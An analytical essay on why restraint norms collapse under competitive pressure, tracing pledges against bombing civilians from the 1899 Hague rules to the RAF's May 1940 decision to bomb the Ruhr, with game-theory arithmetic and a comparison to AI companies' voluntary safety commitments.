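# How restraint norms collapse under competitive pressure, from strategic bombing to AI commitments

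## Restraint norms and why competition strains them

In September 1939, as the Second World War began in Europe, US President Roosevelt (1939) asked every government at war to renounce the bombing of civilian populations and unfortified cities, "upon the understanding" that its opponents did the same. Britain, France, Germany and Poland agreed. By August 1945, British and American air forces had burned dozens of German and Japanese cities, and American crews had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with a single atomic bomb each. These attacks killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Most of the steps in between looked small at the time, or the people who took them presented them as responses to enemy actions.

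Since 2018, companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have also promised to hold back, for instance from weapons work or from releasing a model before its safeguards are ready, while their rivals remained free to do otherwise. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write that one obstacle to a slowdown is each firm's fear that its competitors would not slow down too. A government that holds back its bombers has the same fear about its enemy.

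### Norms, pledges, treaties and laws

A restraint norm is a shared expectation that competitors will not use a weapon or method that is available to them and would give them an advantage. A country without bombers is not showing restraint when it doesn't bomb cities, and nobody needs a norm against a weapon that gives its user no advantage. Competition therefore strains these norms from the start, because competitors can gain an advantage by breaking them.

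Norms differ from pledges, treaties and laws mainly in who can enforce them. No particular body enforces a norm, but those who share it can condemn a violator, shun it or answer in kind. A pledge is a public promise by a government or a company about its own conduct, such as the British and French declaration in Hansard (1939), which limited bombardment to "strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense of the word". The government or company can usually withdraw its pledge, and outsiders can do little in response beyond embarrassing it or dropping their own restraint. A treaty binds the states that join it, and the other members enforce it by protesting, imposing sanctions, suspending their own obligations, or going to an international court if the parties have accepted one. A court or regulator enforces a law, and can punish a violator whether or not the violator still agrees with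 the rule.

A rule can move from one of these forms to another. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies pledged to publish policies for managing severe risks. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), legislation such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly requires such policies. A company that stops publishing them then faces a regulator as well as critics.

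### Terms from bombing and from AI

Strategic bombing is bombing meant to change an enemy's policy or win the war by itself. ACOUP's *Strategic Airpower 101*, an introductory essay on a military history blog, distinguishes it from air attacks that help an army win a battle and from attacks on bridges and railways to slow an enemy army. The rules of 1939 permitted attacks on military objectives, meaning targets whose destruction gives a military advantage. Much came to depend on whether that category included only targets like barracks, or also factories and the homes of their workers.

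Precision bombing is aimed at particular installations, such as an oil plant or a rail yard, while area bombing is aimed at a built-up district as a whole. Because the terms describe only the aim, a raid on a rail yard counts as precision bombing even if it kills as many people in the surrounding streets as an area attack would have. *Most Humane of All Weapons*, a study of American airpower doctrine, argues that the language of precision changed the norm against targeting civilians by giving the process of targeting more weight than the resulting harm to civilians.

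Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that there is no single agreed definition. The Seoul commitments refer to models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, while other definitions add a capacity for severe harm. Some critics regard the term as hype that draws attention from present harms to hypothetical ones. If the term is defined by capability, a promise about "frontier models" covers different models each year, and whether it covers a company's model depends partly on what its rivals have built.

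A safety framework is a company's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities in a model require which safeguards. If tests show, for example, that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company commits to adding specified protections before releasing it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. The evaluation group METR compared twelve published policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. A company that halts under these conditions gives up an opportunity that a competitor might take.

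### Why a single round favours breaking

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that studied game theory partly for its relevance to nuclear strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* retells the story behind the name. Two arrested robbers are held in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each a deal for confessing. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

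The robbers could instead be two air forces or two AI companies, each choosing whether to keep a restraint or break it. In each cell of the table, the first number is side A's payoff and the second is side B's.

| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers in the table are illustrative and show how good each side considers each outcome. They reflect the welfare of the people being bombed only to the extent that the side making the choice cares about them.

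If B keeps the restraint, A gets 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. A does better by breaking it in either case, so A has reason to do so even without malice or a prediction of what B will do. B faces the same payoffs, so both break the restraint and get 1 each, when they could have gotten 3 each by keeping it.

Exchanging promises beforehand doesn't change these payoffs, but a penalty does. Suppose a court could take more than 2 points from whoever breaks the restraint. Breaking it would then yield less than 3 against a rival that keeps it and less than −1 against one that breaks it. Keeping it would yield 3 and 0, so keeping would be the better choice in both cases. This is the practical difference between a law and a pledge. Two states at war have no such court, and AI companies have had one only recently, for some of their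 promises.

### How repetition can sustain restraint

Rivals usually face each other more than once. An air force decides every night what to bomb, and an AI company decides with each new model what to test and what to release. A side that breaks a restraint norm can lose its rival's restraint in later rounds, and that loss may outweigh the gain.

*Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, calculates how much a side must care about the future to keep the restraint, given the payoffs above. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a side gives to the next round relative to the present one; the round after that gets *d*², and so on. Suppose each side keeps the restraint as long as neither has broken it, each sees a breach at once, and after any breach both abandon the restraint for good.

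- Keeping forever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*).
- Breaking now is worth 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Keeping is at least as good as breaking when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what a side gains by breaking first, and the denominator is how much better off it is breaking alone than when everyone breaks. At *d* = 0.4, keeping is worth 5 and breaking about 5.7, so restraint fails. At *d* = 0.6, keeping is worth 7.5 and breaking 6.5.

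The weight *d* reflects patience, but it also falls when a side doubts that there will be a next round. A government that expects to win or lose the war within weeks has little reason to protect next year's restraint. If both sides know which round will be the last, both will break the norm in that round, because no later round remains in which to punish a breach. That leaves no future restraint to protect in the round before, so both break the norm then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

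Even above 0.5, restraint is possible but not assured. If each side expects the other to break in every round, breaking is the best reply, so mutual breaking also sustains itself. Below 0.5, no harsher threat could sustain full restraint, because a side can always get at least 1 per round by breaking. The threshold depends on the assumptions above, and it rises if detection is slow or a prize is large enough to settle the contest.

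Mistakes also damage cooperation. If retaliation is permanent, one stray bomb mistaken for a deliberate attack ends cooperation forever. A milder rule, tit for tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it copes badly with errors. When both players use it, a single slip sets off a long run of alternating retaliation. If they slip occasionally over a long game, their average payoff drifts towards that of two players who choose at random, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. With the payoffs used here, that average is 2.25 a round instead of 3. Ignoring some apparent breaches helps when errors are rare, but a side that forgives too readily invites its rival to exploit it.

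Whether AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma is debatable. OpenAI worried in its Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which, unlike in the table above, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits once the leading firm's capabilities outrun safety research. In their model, if that risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint from a level start is not. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and at high risk, racing at full speed no longer can. Whether a company thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how dangerous it believes the race is, and two companies may well disagree about that.

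The table also treats the two sides as equals, but whether a side is ahead or behind seems to matter. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory version of an AI race in which participants based their choices partly on the opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Players in an experiment risk far less than a war cabinet or a company's board does, so the result shows a tendency but gives little indication of how strong it is outside the laboratory.

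### Four proposed mechanisms and the evidence for them

The arithmetic explains why restraint is fragile. It leaves open how people who had promised restraint, often sincerely, came to abandon it. Historians and psychologists have offered four main answers:

- Reciprocity: each side keeps the restraint on condition that the other keeps it, and answers a breach in kind.
- Incremental precedent: a small departure becomes the accepted baseline from which people judge the next one.
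- Sunk cost: leaders invest more in a failing course because of resources that they have already spent and cannot recover.
- Dehumanization: people come to see or describe others as less than human, which weakens the inhibition against harming them.

All four are easy to tell as stories after the event, so plausibility is not enough to establish any of them. Statements that decision-makers made before acting are better evidence than later ones, and private statements are better evidence than speeches. On 12 September 1939 the British government (1939) sent Washington a statement of its bombing orders, marked highly confidential, and asked that it receive no publicity. The orders told commanders to attack only military objectives and, where possible, ones they could hit without loss of civilian life. The request for secrecy makes it unlikely that the promise was purely for show, but Britain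 also wanted American goodwill, so the orders themselves are better evidence than the statement sent to Washington. Hitler's public description of the bombing of London as revenge for British raids on Berlin is much weaker evidence of motive. He was justifying attacks on a city, and ACOUP points out that German aircraft had bombed Polish civilians the year before.

The best evidence for reciprocity would be a record of leaders naming a particular enemy attack as their reason and saying that they would otherwise have held back. The enemy's breach must come before the response, so plans and orders that predate the breach count against the explanation. So does a campaign that keeps growing after the enemy's attacks have tapered off. If reciprocity is the explanation, the same air force should also have treated opponents who kept the restraint differently from those who did not.

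If incremental precedent explains the collapse of a norm, the records should show many small steps, with officials justifying each by its closeness to the last ("we already bomb the port") and no longer checking it against the original rule. Precedent explains little if a government went from dropping leaflets to firebombing cities in one decision. Rules with a single sharp line, such as a ban on any use of a weapon, should also last longer than rules that depend on degree.

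Sunk cost is the hardest of the four to establish. Using a bomber fleet because it already exists can be sensible, since the money is already spent and flying the aircraft costs comparatively little. Sunk cost is at work only if past spending or deaths push leaders further than the expected results would justify. Signs of this would include arguments that earlier losses must not have been in vain, and escalation that follows failure more often than success. Testing for it would mean comparing an air force with one that had the same prospects but had spent and lost less. An institution's stake in its own future is a different motive from sunk cost. Between the wars, ACOUP notes, strategic bombing was the main argument for giving air forces their own budgets and independence from the army, which gave airmen a reason to believe in it before they had invested much in it.

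Degrading language is evidence that dehumanization weakened restraint only if the people who chose the targets used it before they chose them. Contempt for an enemy population often grows during a campaign and serves to excuse what has already happened. The natural test is to compare one air force's conduct against two enemies. ACOUP attributes the weaker American scruples about bombing Japanese civilians largely to racism, but the campaigns against Germany and Japan also differed in date, weather and building materials, and a fair comparison has to allow for those differences.

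A simpler explanation than any of these is that leaders broke the restraint because they expected to gain by it. British crews switched to night raids because daylight raids were expected to cause losses that Britain could not sustain, and at night they could not find targets much smaller than a city. The 5 in the table already represents that expected gain, so this case needs no psychological explanation. The other mechanisms are useful only where they explain something that expected gain does not, such as why a restraint gave way when it did, or why a campaign continued after its results had disappointed the people running it. AI companies seldom make their internal deliberations public, so explanations of their behavior have to rely more on when a company rewrote its policy and what its rivals had released in the weeks before.

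## Rules and pledges against bombing civilians, 1899 to September 1939

### The Hague rules of 1899 and 1907

Governments first agreed not to bomb from the air in 1899, four years before the first powered airplane flew. At a peace conference in The Hague, they promised not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons or by similar new methods. The delegates originally planned a permanent ban, but an American representative reopened the question and they settled on five years. Governments gave up little military advantage, because balloons drifted with the wind and their crews could hardly aim.

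A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, to last until the close of a third conference, which never met. Airplanes could fly by 1907, and fewer governments wanted to give up the option of bombing from the air. In Hansard (1923), a member of parliament wanted Britain to observe the ban at least against enemies without aircraft. The British air minister, Samuel Hoare, replied that an enemy's lack of aircraft made no difference. He said Britain did not act on the declaration because it applied only to wars in which every participant had joined it, and very few states had ratified it. France and Germany were among those that had not. If a single outsider entered a war, the ban lapsed for everyone in it.

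The 1907 conference also prohibited the bombardment, "by whatever means", of undefended towns, villages and buildings. This rule made sense for armies, which can march into an undefended town and so have no reason to shell it. A bomber crew can't occupy a town, and may want to destroy an arms plant hundreds of miles from its own army. The rule protected that plant if the town around it was undefended, but it did little for families in a garrison town. The Peace Palace Library notes that the 1907 conventions did not prohibit indiscriminate bombardment of non-combatants in defended places.

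According to Garner's *Proposed Rules for the Regulation of Aerial Warfare* (1924), few treaty rules and little custom governed air warfare when the First World War began. German air raids killed at least 1,284 people in Britain and 275 in Paris, and Allied raids killed 746 German civilians. These numbers were very small compared with the losses at the front, but the raids reached people whom distance had previously protected. Both sides defended their raids partly by saying they had aimed at targets of military value. Alexander (2007) argues that the war changed the legal standing of civilians in two opposite ways, because their work had become essential to the war effort, which made them a target, while propaganda portrayed them as vulnerable and deserving of protection.

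### The draft rules of 1923

Lawyers tried to settle that conflict at The Hague between December 1922 and February 1923. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands sent delegations, with military officers as technical advisers, to draft rules for radio and aircraft in war. The Commission of Jurists' *Rules concerning the Control of Wireless Telegraphy in Time of War* (1923) replaced the test of whether a town was defended with a test of what the attacker was aiming at.

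Article 22 forbade bombing to terrorize civilians, destroy private property without military character, or injure non-combatants. Article 24 permitted bombing only against military objectives, defined as targets whose destruction would give "an obvious military advantage". The permitted targets were military forces, works, establishments and depots, important and well-known arms factories, and transport lines in military use. Away from the land battle, a crew could not attack such a target if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, it could bomb a town if it had good reason to think that the troops gathered there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. A state that broke these rules owed compensation.

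The delegations had disagreed most about targets far from the front. The Dutch and Japanese wanted to ban all bombing of towns there. Italy wanted to allow attacks on military objectives only if civilians were not harmed, and the United States wanted to let the attacker weigh the target's importance against the danger to civilians. The final text was a compromise, but it left the bomber crew to judge what counted as indiscriminate.

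Critics saw the difficulty at once. Elbridge Colby, a US Army captain, observed in 1925 that the rules required crews to aim at military objectives but not to hit them. He thought it reasonable to attack a target even if only 5 percent of the bombs would hit it. Paul Whitcomb Williams asked why a mill that wove army cloth should be a target if a plant that packed the army's meat was not. He considered the rules "worse than useless" because they gave an appearance of legality to acts a government might otherwise have hesitated to commit.

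None of the six governments adopted the rules. A British air minister told the Commons that Britain had taken no steps to ratify them because the powers had not all agreed, but he did not name those that objected (Hansard, 1930). The jurists had explained that they did not propose a total ban because no state would risk "fettering its own liberty of action" when its opponents might refuse to do the same. Waiting for unanimous agreement stalled the milder rules too, since any one power could hold up the rest.

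Later pledges still used the vocabulary of the rules. The U.S. Naval Institute (1934) called the rules the best thought so far on what an international convention might contain, though it noted that they did not define aerial bombardment. They provided for outside inspection only in the protected zones that a state could register around its great historic monuments, not in places where people lived. A commission of three neutral representatives would check that the state was not using the monuments or the zones for military purposes.

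### Colonial bombing and theories of morale

Several of the governments that negotiated in The Hague were bombing people elsewhere. An Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an airplane near Tripoli in 1911. Britain bombed Afghan cities in 1919 and Somaliland in 1920. Two months before the jurists met, it gave its air force the main role in controlling Iraq, a method known as air policing. Scoop's *How The United States Reversed Its Policy On Bombing Civilians* lists further attacks in the 1920s, including French bombing of Damascus and American bombing in Nicaragua, and claims that none caused a public outcry.

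Legal writers in Britain and the United States mostly left these campaigns out of their debates about civilians, discussing the German raids on London at length but ignoring the British raids on Kabul. Colby wrote that among "savages" war included everyone, so the distinction between combatants and non-combatants did not apply. This is early evidence of dehumanization, and it preceded later campaigns rather than excusing them afterwards. Dehumanization better explains who was left outside the norm than why Europeans later bombed each other. British politicians who accepted air policing in Iraq continued to condemn attacks on European towns.

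Meanwhile, military theorists were giving reasons to bomb Europeans too. Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, argued in 1921 that no defense could stop a bomber fleet and that attacks on cities would make civilians demand peace. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force in the 1920s, had claimed on very little evidence that the effect of bombing on morale outweighed the physical damage by twenty to one. The British air strategist P. R. C. Groves wrote that the real objective in war had always been "the will of the enemy people".

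These theories conflicted with Article 22, but an air force could get around it by bombing a factory or dock in a crowded city and treating the fear this caused as an added benefit. Colby predicted that commanders would do this and speak only of military objectives. The theories also made striking first look more rewarding. If bombing could end a war in days, a government had little reason to fear that its enemy would abandon restraint in the months after. But the theories also made retaliation look terrible. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the Commons that "the bomber will always get through" during a debate on disarmament in November 1932.

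### The failure at Geneva

The disarmament conference that Baldwin had in mind had opened in Geneva that February. In July 1932 its delegates resolved to prohibit air attacks on civilians absolutely, and to abolish all bombing from the air if they could agree on measures to make the ban effective, but they never agreed on any. A country that scrapped its bombers could convert its airliners into new ones, so France wanted international control of civil aviation, which other governments resisted. Britain's draft convention of March 1933 would have abolished bombing except for "police purposes" in outlying regions. That exception would have let Britain keep some bombers and their crews, which other states would have wanted eliminated. Germany walked out in October 1933, and the conference faded the following year without producing a convention.

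The talks would probably have collapsed over civil aviation or German rearmament even without the British exception for police bombing, but the exception outlasted them. In June 1938, according to the Auckland Star's *HUMANISE RULES AND PRACTICES OF WAR* (1938), Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain indicated that Britain would gladly give up police bombing as part of a general abolition, and defended the safeguards under which it took place. Hansard (1938) records that a few days later the Labour member Reginald Sorensen asked him to end it outright and to propose that the powers dismantle their military aircraft and exchange observers. Chamberlain referred him to an earlier answer and to that afternoon's debate.

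### Spain and China

By the time of that debate, bombers had attacked cities in two wars. Japanese aircraft bombed Shanghai in 1932, and in April 1937 German and Italian aircraft supporting General Franco's rebellion in Spain destroyed much of the Basque town of Guernica. Scoop's *From Guernica to Hiroshima* quotes Archibald Sinclair, the British Liberal leader, calling the attack on Guernica "a deliberate effort to use air power as an instrument of terrorism". Franco's side denied responsibility and blamed retreating Basques for the fires. The denial implies that the attackers expected condemnation and wanted to avoid it.

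A year later some attackers were more open. In the Commons debate of 21 June 1938, quoted in Airminded's *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — I* (2011), the Labour member Philip Noel-Baker described the bombing of Barcelona that March, when Franco's forces threatened to send aircraft back every three hours until the city surrendered. He also cited a Japanese spokesman who had said that Japan was bombing to show the Chinese "the futility of resistance". Noel-Baker found this avowed policy more frightening than the casualties. Another speaker, quoted in Airminded's *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — III* (2011), cited an estimated 3,000 civilians killed in Canton in two weeks and more than 1,000 casualties in Barcelona in three days. The speakers were opposition politicians pressing the government to act, and the figures were wartime estimates.

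Foreign governments condemned these attacks but did little to punish them. The Spectator's *THE RIGHT TO BOMB* (1938) judged that the protests had only encouraged the perpetrators. Baker (2023), in *To Bomb or Not To Bomb*, measured the strength of the norm against strategic bombing by how consistently states and international bodies support it and criticize violations, and by how firmly law and institutions establish it. She found that enforcement best explained the norm's rise and fall. In 1938 the criticism was loud, but no treaty on air warfare was in force and an attacker could expect no penalty.

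Britain sent a commission to investigate air raids in Spain. In January 1939 the League of Nations concluded from the commission's findings that some attacks had hit civilians "either intentionally or negligently", according to the newspaper report *LEAGUE RESOLUTIONS*. Outsiders could therefore establish what had happened in at least some raids, though not always what the crews had intended. The League Council condemned the attacks, but by then Franco had nearly won the civil war.

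### Chamberlain's principles and the League resolution

Replying to Noel-Baker, Chamberlain named three principles that he believed already applied to air warfare. Airminded's *Debating bombing and foreign intervention — II* reproduces them:

- Deliberate attacks on civilian populations violate international law.
- Airmen may aim only at legitimate military objectives that they can identify.
- They must take reasonable care not to bomb civilians nearby through carelessness.

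Chamberlain then explained how hard the principles would be to apply. He asked whether a church became a military objective if an army division put its headquarters there. A crew flying at over 300 miles an hour had to release its bombs miles before the target, so it was difficult to judge when a bad shot became unreasonable carelessness. An attacker could always claim to have aimed at something military, and its victims would struggle to prove otherwise. Chamberlain nevertheless said that deliberate attacks on civilians had taken place in Spain and China. He also doubted that such attacks would ever win a war, unlike the theorists who thought bombing could do so by breaking civilian morale.

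Britain took the principles to the League, whose Assembly adopted them on 30 September 1938. Richard Butler, a junior Foreign Office minister, reported in Hansard (1939) that 49 states had been represented. Germany, Italy and Japan, whose aircraft had done most of the recent bombing, were absent because they had already left the League. The resolution described the principles as a necessary basis for later regulations, leaving definitions and enforcement to a further agreement. When a member asked in March 1939 when the resolution would take effect, Butler said that practical steps to secure observance were under consideration.

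The Spectator's *The Bombing of Civilians* had said the British proposals held "little more than a melancholy academic interest". It argued that an agreement would be valuable only if it was practicable and people were confident that everyone would observe it. Even if every government signed, it said, no country would think a single gas mask unnecessary. On 1 August 1939, a month before the war, Sorensen asked the government to appeal directly to Germany to limit bombing. According to the newspaper report *AERIAL BOMBING*, Butler referred him back to the principles of 1938.

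### Roosevelt's appeal

On 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland, Roosevelt cabled London, Paris, Rome, Berlin and Warsaw. He asked each government to affirm publicly that its forces would "in no event, and under no circumstances" bomb civilian populations or unfortified cities, on the understanding that "all of their opponents" would scrupulously observe the same rules.

The two halves of this sentence are hard to reconcile. The ending could be read as an expectation, which left a government bound even after an enemy bombed cities, or as a condition, which released it once an enemy did so. The ambiguity probably made quick acceptance easier, since a government could endorse the absolute words in public and rely on the condition later. The phrase "all of their opponents" was also a problem in a war between alliances, because on a strict reading a breach by one enemy country released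 a government from its promise towards that country's allies as well.

Roosevelt also used older categories than those lawyers had developed since 1923. His term "unfortified cities" resembles the undefended towns of the 1907 rules, and his message did not mention military objectives. It left unclear whether anti-aircraft guns made a city fortified, and whether a crew could attack a barracks in an unfortified one.

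### The replies

The French reply, which the American ambassador Bullitt (1939) forwarded that evening, restated the appeal in absolute terms, "in every case and in every circumstance", but ended with a reservation. The British government repeated Roosevelt's condition almost word for word. Hitler's reply, which Hansard (1939) records the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, reading out, used the word "unconditionally" but set a condition two sentences later.

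| | Promise | Permitted targets | Condition | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | No bombing of civilian populations; orders already given | "Strictly military objectives" | The adversary observes the same restrictions | "Any action which it might consider appropriate" |
| **Britain** | No bombing of civilian populations or unfortified cities; already settled policy | "Strictly military objectives" | All opponents scrupulously observe the same rules | Unstated on 1 September; a joint declaration with France then reserved "all such action as they may consider appropriate" |
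| **Germany** | An order confining the air force to military objectives | "Military objectives" | Opposing air forces keep the same rule | The order need not stand |

Hitler unconditionally endorsed only the request for a public declaration. He called the restraint itself an order to his air force and said that its "maintenance" depended on the enemy. In his speech to the German parliament that day, which the French ambassador summarized in *The Outbreak of Hostilities*, he promised to spare women and children, but said that if the enemy took this as permission to do as it pleased, it would receive a reply that would deprive it "of hearing and sight". France and Britain had only reserved the right to respond, while Hitler threatened a response worse than the original attack.

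According to the newspaper report *Britain, France Will Fight “Civilised” War*, Poland replied that its civilian losses already made German compliance doubtful. Italy replied that the matter did not concern it because it would take no initiative in military operations.

In their replies, all three governments in the table limited bombing to military objectives, and only Britain also repeated Roosevelt's words about unfortified cities. This limit extended protection to non-military buildings in fortified cities, but it also allowed attacks on military objectives in unfortified ones. None of the replies defined "military objectives".

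Britain defined military targets in orders that it sent confidentially to Washington on 12 September. The orders listed warships, dockyards, fortifications, barracks, airfields, troop transports, military traffic and the forces' own stores and fuel. Permission to bomb stores did not extend to factories, although the 1923 draft would have allowed attacks on important arms plants. The orders also called it illegal to bomb a populated area in the hope of hitting a target that a crew could not precisely locate. Crews might have to spare even an unquestionably military target, such as a troopship at a commercial wharf, if the danger to the town was out of proportion to the target's importance.

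The orders were stricter than the law as Britain understood it. They presented the restrictions as measures it might be "expedient to adopt at the outset of the war", and explicitly not as a definition of legitimate targets. Britain could therefore add factories to the list later and still claim to be within the law. Lord Mottistone, a former war minister, warned the House of Lords on 13 September where that might lead. Hansard records him quoting a fellow member who had called it "a slippery slope": first a little factory in a little town, then a larger town, then a city, and finally the capitals of both sides. Lord Strabolgi, speaking for Labour, wanted freedom to take the first of these steps if Germany attacked British civilians. He said Britain should not attack German civilians deliberately, but should strike at Germany's economic and military strength even if many civilians died.

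### What the pledges left open

The governments had promised Roosevelt to spare civilians without agreeing on what the promise covered. Their replies left unclear whether factories were military objectives, and whether the promise protected nearby houses from bombs that missed. In London, it was even uncertain whether Germany had made the promise. Halifax told the Lords on 13 September that Germany's reply to Roosevelt had, as far as he knew, covered only gas. He corrected himself the next day, but when Strabolgi asked whether the promise applied to Poland, he could only say that he saw no limitation in its wording.

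No government had accepted an observer. Britain's commission in Spain offered a model, and Sorensen had suggested exchanging observers, but Roosevelt asked for neither a commission nor an exchange. The U.S. State Department (1939) only acknowledged receiving the Anglo-French declaration. According to a British minister in Hansard (1943), German aircraft had already bombed Warsaw six times on the day of the appeal. Roosevelt could not investigate or penalize such attacks, and on 18 September he appealed to the belligerents again.

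The replies also set no limit on what a government could do after a breach. They did not distinguish a stray bomb from a planned attack on a city, and they required no warning, inquiry or proportionate response before a government declared itself free of its pledge. The British orders barred commanders from relaxing the restrictions "even in retaliation" until London sent new instructions. This prevented a local commander from starting a round of reprisals, but it did not restrict the government itself. Each side would judge for itself whether its enemy had broken the rules, so a government could abandon its promise simply by accusing the other side of a breach. The Spectator's *NEWS OF THE WEEK* (1939) noted on 15 September that Hitler's headquarters had already made such an accusation against the Poles.

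## From Warsaw to the Blitz: how mutual restraint ended, 1939 to 1940

### Warsaw, September 1939

German aircraft bombed Polish towns from the first day of the war. Their main tasks were to destroy the Polish air force and help the army advance, and crews attacked railways, barracks and power stations even where people lived next to them. By 25 September German troops had surrounded Warsaw, but its defenders had refused to surrender. That day several hundred aircraft dropped more than 500 tons of explosives and incendiaries on the city while artillery shelled it. The garrison gave up within three days.

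A week before that raid, Poland's president had told Washington that German bombs had killed or wounded thousands of civilians in towns without any considerable military objective. Roosevelt (1939) replied in his *Message to the President of Poland on Bombing of Civilians* that American officials in Poland had sent similar reports, and he asked all the governments at war to renew their orders against such bombing.

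Historians still disagree about whether Germany broke its promise. Richard Overy, a British historian of the air war, sees the German air campaign in Poland as close support for the army, in which raids on power supplies inevitably killed civilians. Stephenson (2013), in a review of Overy's *The Bombing War*, replies that this depends on whether a gasworks beside people's homes is a military target. She adds that artillery caused many of the deaths in Warsaw, but that Germany had no right to bombard the city in any case.

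The British air staff took the harsher view at the time. *The Bombers and the Bombed* (Overy, 2014) reports that Cyril Newall, the chief of the air staff, told a commander in France in October 1939 that German conduct in Poland had released Britain from its restrictions. "Our action is now governed entirely by expediency", he wrote. Britain nevertheless did not bomb German cities for another seven months.

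### The quiet months in the west

The British and French staffs agreed in the spring of 1939 to attack only narrowly defined military targets, at sea or at the front. British crews could therefore attack German warships and naval targets on the coast and the North Sea islands, but they flew over the rest of Germany only to drop leaflets. A raid on the German coast on 4 September lost 23 percent of its aircraft, and one on Heligoland later that month lost half. From October the heavier bombers flew mainly at night, when crews found it almost impossible to locate a particular target.

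Britain and France had several reasons to wait. The French feared German reprisals while their factories lacked protection. Bomber Command, the Royal Air Force's bomber arm, had only 488 aircraft, and an Air Ministry instruction stated that unrestricted air warfare was "not in the interests of Great Britain". The British government also wanted neutral countries to see that the democracies had not broken the rules first. Since law, fear of reprisals and military weakness all led to the same orders, it is hard to tell from these months how strong the norm was by itself.

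In October 1939 the British government decided that the RAF would abandon its restraint, or "take the gloves off", if German aircraft began killing large numbers of civilians. This resembles the harshest strategy in the repeated game, in which one breach ends cooperation for good. The condition set no threshold for the number of deaths and left unclear whether Polish deaths counted.

In March 1940 a German raid on the naval base at Scapa Flow, in Orkney, killed a man in a nearby cottage, the first civilian to die in Britain from bombing in the war. The RAF responded by attacking the naval air base at Hörnum, on the island of Sylt. *Airpower in 20th Century*, a collection on air doctrine, notes that the RAF would have preferred to attack the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Both targets were naval bases far from any large city, and neither side took the exchange further.

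Some British officials were already preparing to justify a larger step. Churchill, then navy minister, complained that the Air Ministry had not publicized the death at Scapa Flow as the likely start of "deliberate horror raids on civilians". In April the propaganda department of the Ministry of Economic Warfare suggested describing German reconnaissance flights as failed bombing raids, so that Britain could justify retaliating.

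### Freiburg and Rotterdam

On 10 May 1940, as Germany invaded France and the Low Countries, three German bombers took off from Landsberg in Bavaria to bomb an airfield in eastern France. They lost their formation in cloud over the Black Forest. Their leader saw Freiburg, a large German town with an airfield, through a gap, mistook it for his target and bombed it. The bombs killed 57 people, including 22 children.

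The German historian Hoch (1956), in *Der Luftangriff auf Freiburg am 10. Mai 1940*, reconstructed the mistaken German bombing of Freiburg from surviving documents and dozens of witnesses. Observers near the town had recognized the aircraft as German through field glasses. Inspectors dug up an unexploded German bomb whose whistle was fixed to the tail fins with an unusual mixture of screws and rivets, which pointed to three Bavarian airfields. Bombers had taken off that afternoon from only one of them, Landsberg. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, was furious when the first report reached him, but he rubbed his hands with pleasure that evening when German radio blamed the enemy.

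In its announcement, Germany called Freiburg an open town without military installations and threatened to answer every further planned attack on German civilians by sending five times as many aircraft against a British or French city. Propagandists first blamed the French and later the British. Hoch found that the air force ended its inquiry into the crews because Hitler could no longer retract the story without damaging Germany's prestige. Most Germans therefore had reason to believe that the Allies had begun bombing civilians on the first day of the western campaign.

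Four days later, German commanders threatened to destroy Rotterdam unless it surrendered, hoping to break Dutch resistance at the city's bridges. Talks had begun when the bombers arrived, and a recall signal reached only some of the crews. The rest set the old center on fire, killing about 850 people, and the Netherlands capitulated that evening. German commanders could describe the raid as support for troops attacking a defended city, but people abroad heard that 30,000 had died and saw it as an act of terror.

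### The British decision to bomb the Ruhr

British bombers had attacked targets in Germany before Rotterdam burned. On the night of 10 May, nine bombers attacked supply routes near the border towns of Geldern, Kleve and Wesel, according to Hoch. The following night, 37 bombers attacked roads, railways and industry in the Rhineland city of München Gladbach, killing four people, including an Englishwoman who lived there.

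Churchill became prime minister on 10 May. Two days later he told his War Cabinet that German conduct had given the Allies "ample justification" for retaliating. On 13 May ministers discussed whether the battle in France was going badly enough to justify bombing Germany. They returned to the question on 15 May, after the French premier, Paul Reynaud, had sent grave warnings. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, they considered together whether to send more fighters to France and whether to attack military objectives in the Ruhr and elsewhere east of the Rhine. The ministers refused to send the fighters but approved the attacks, which the French government opposed because it expected reprisals.

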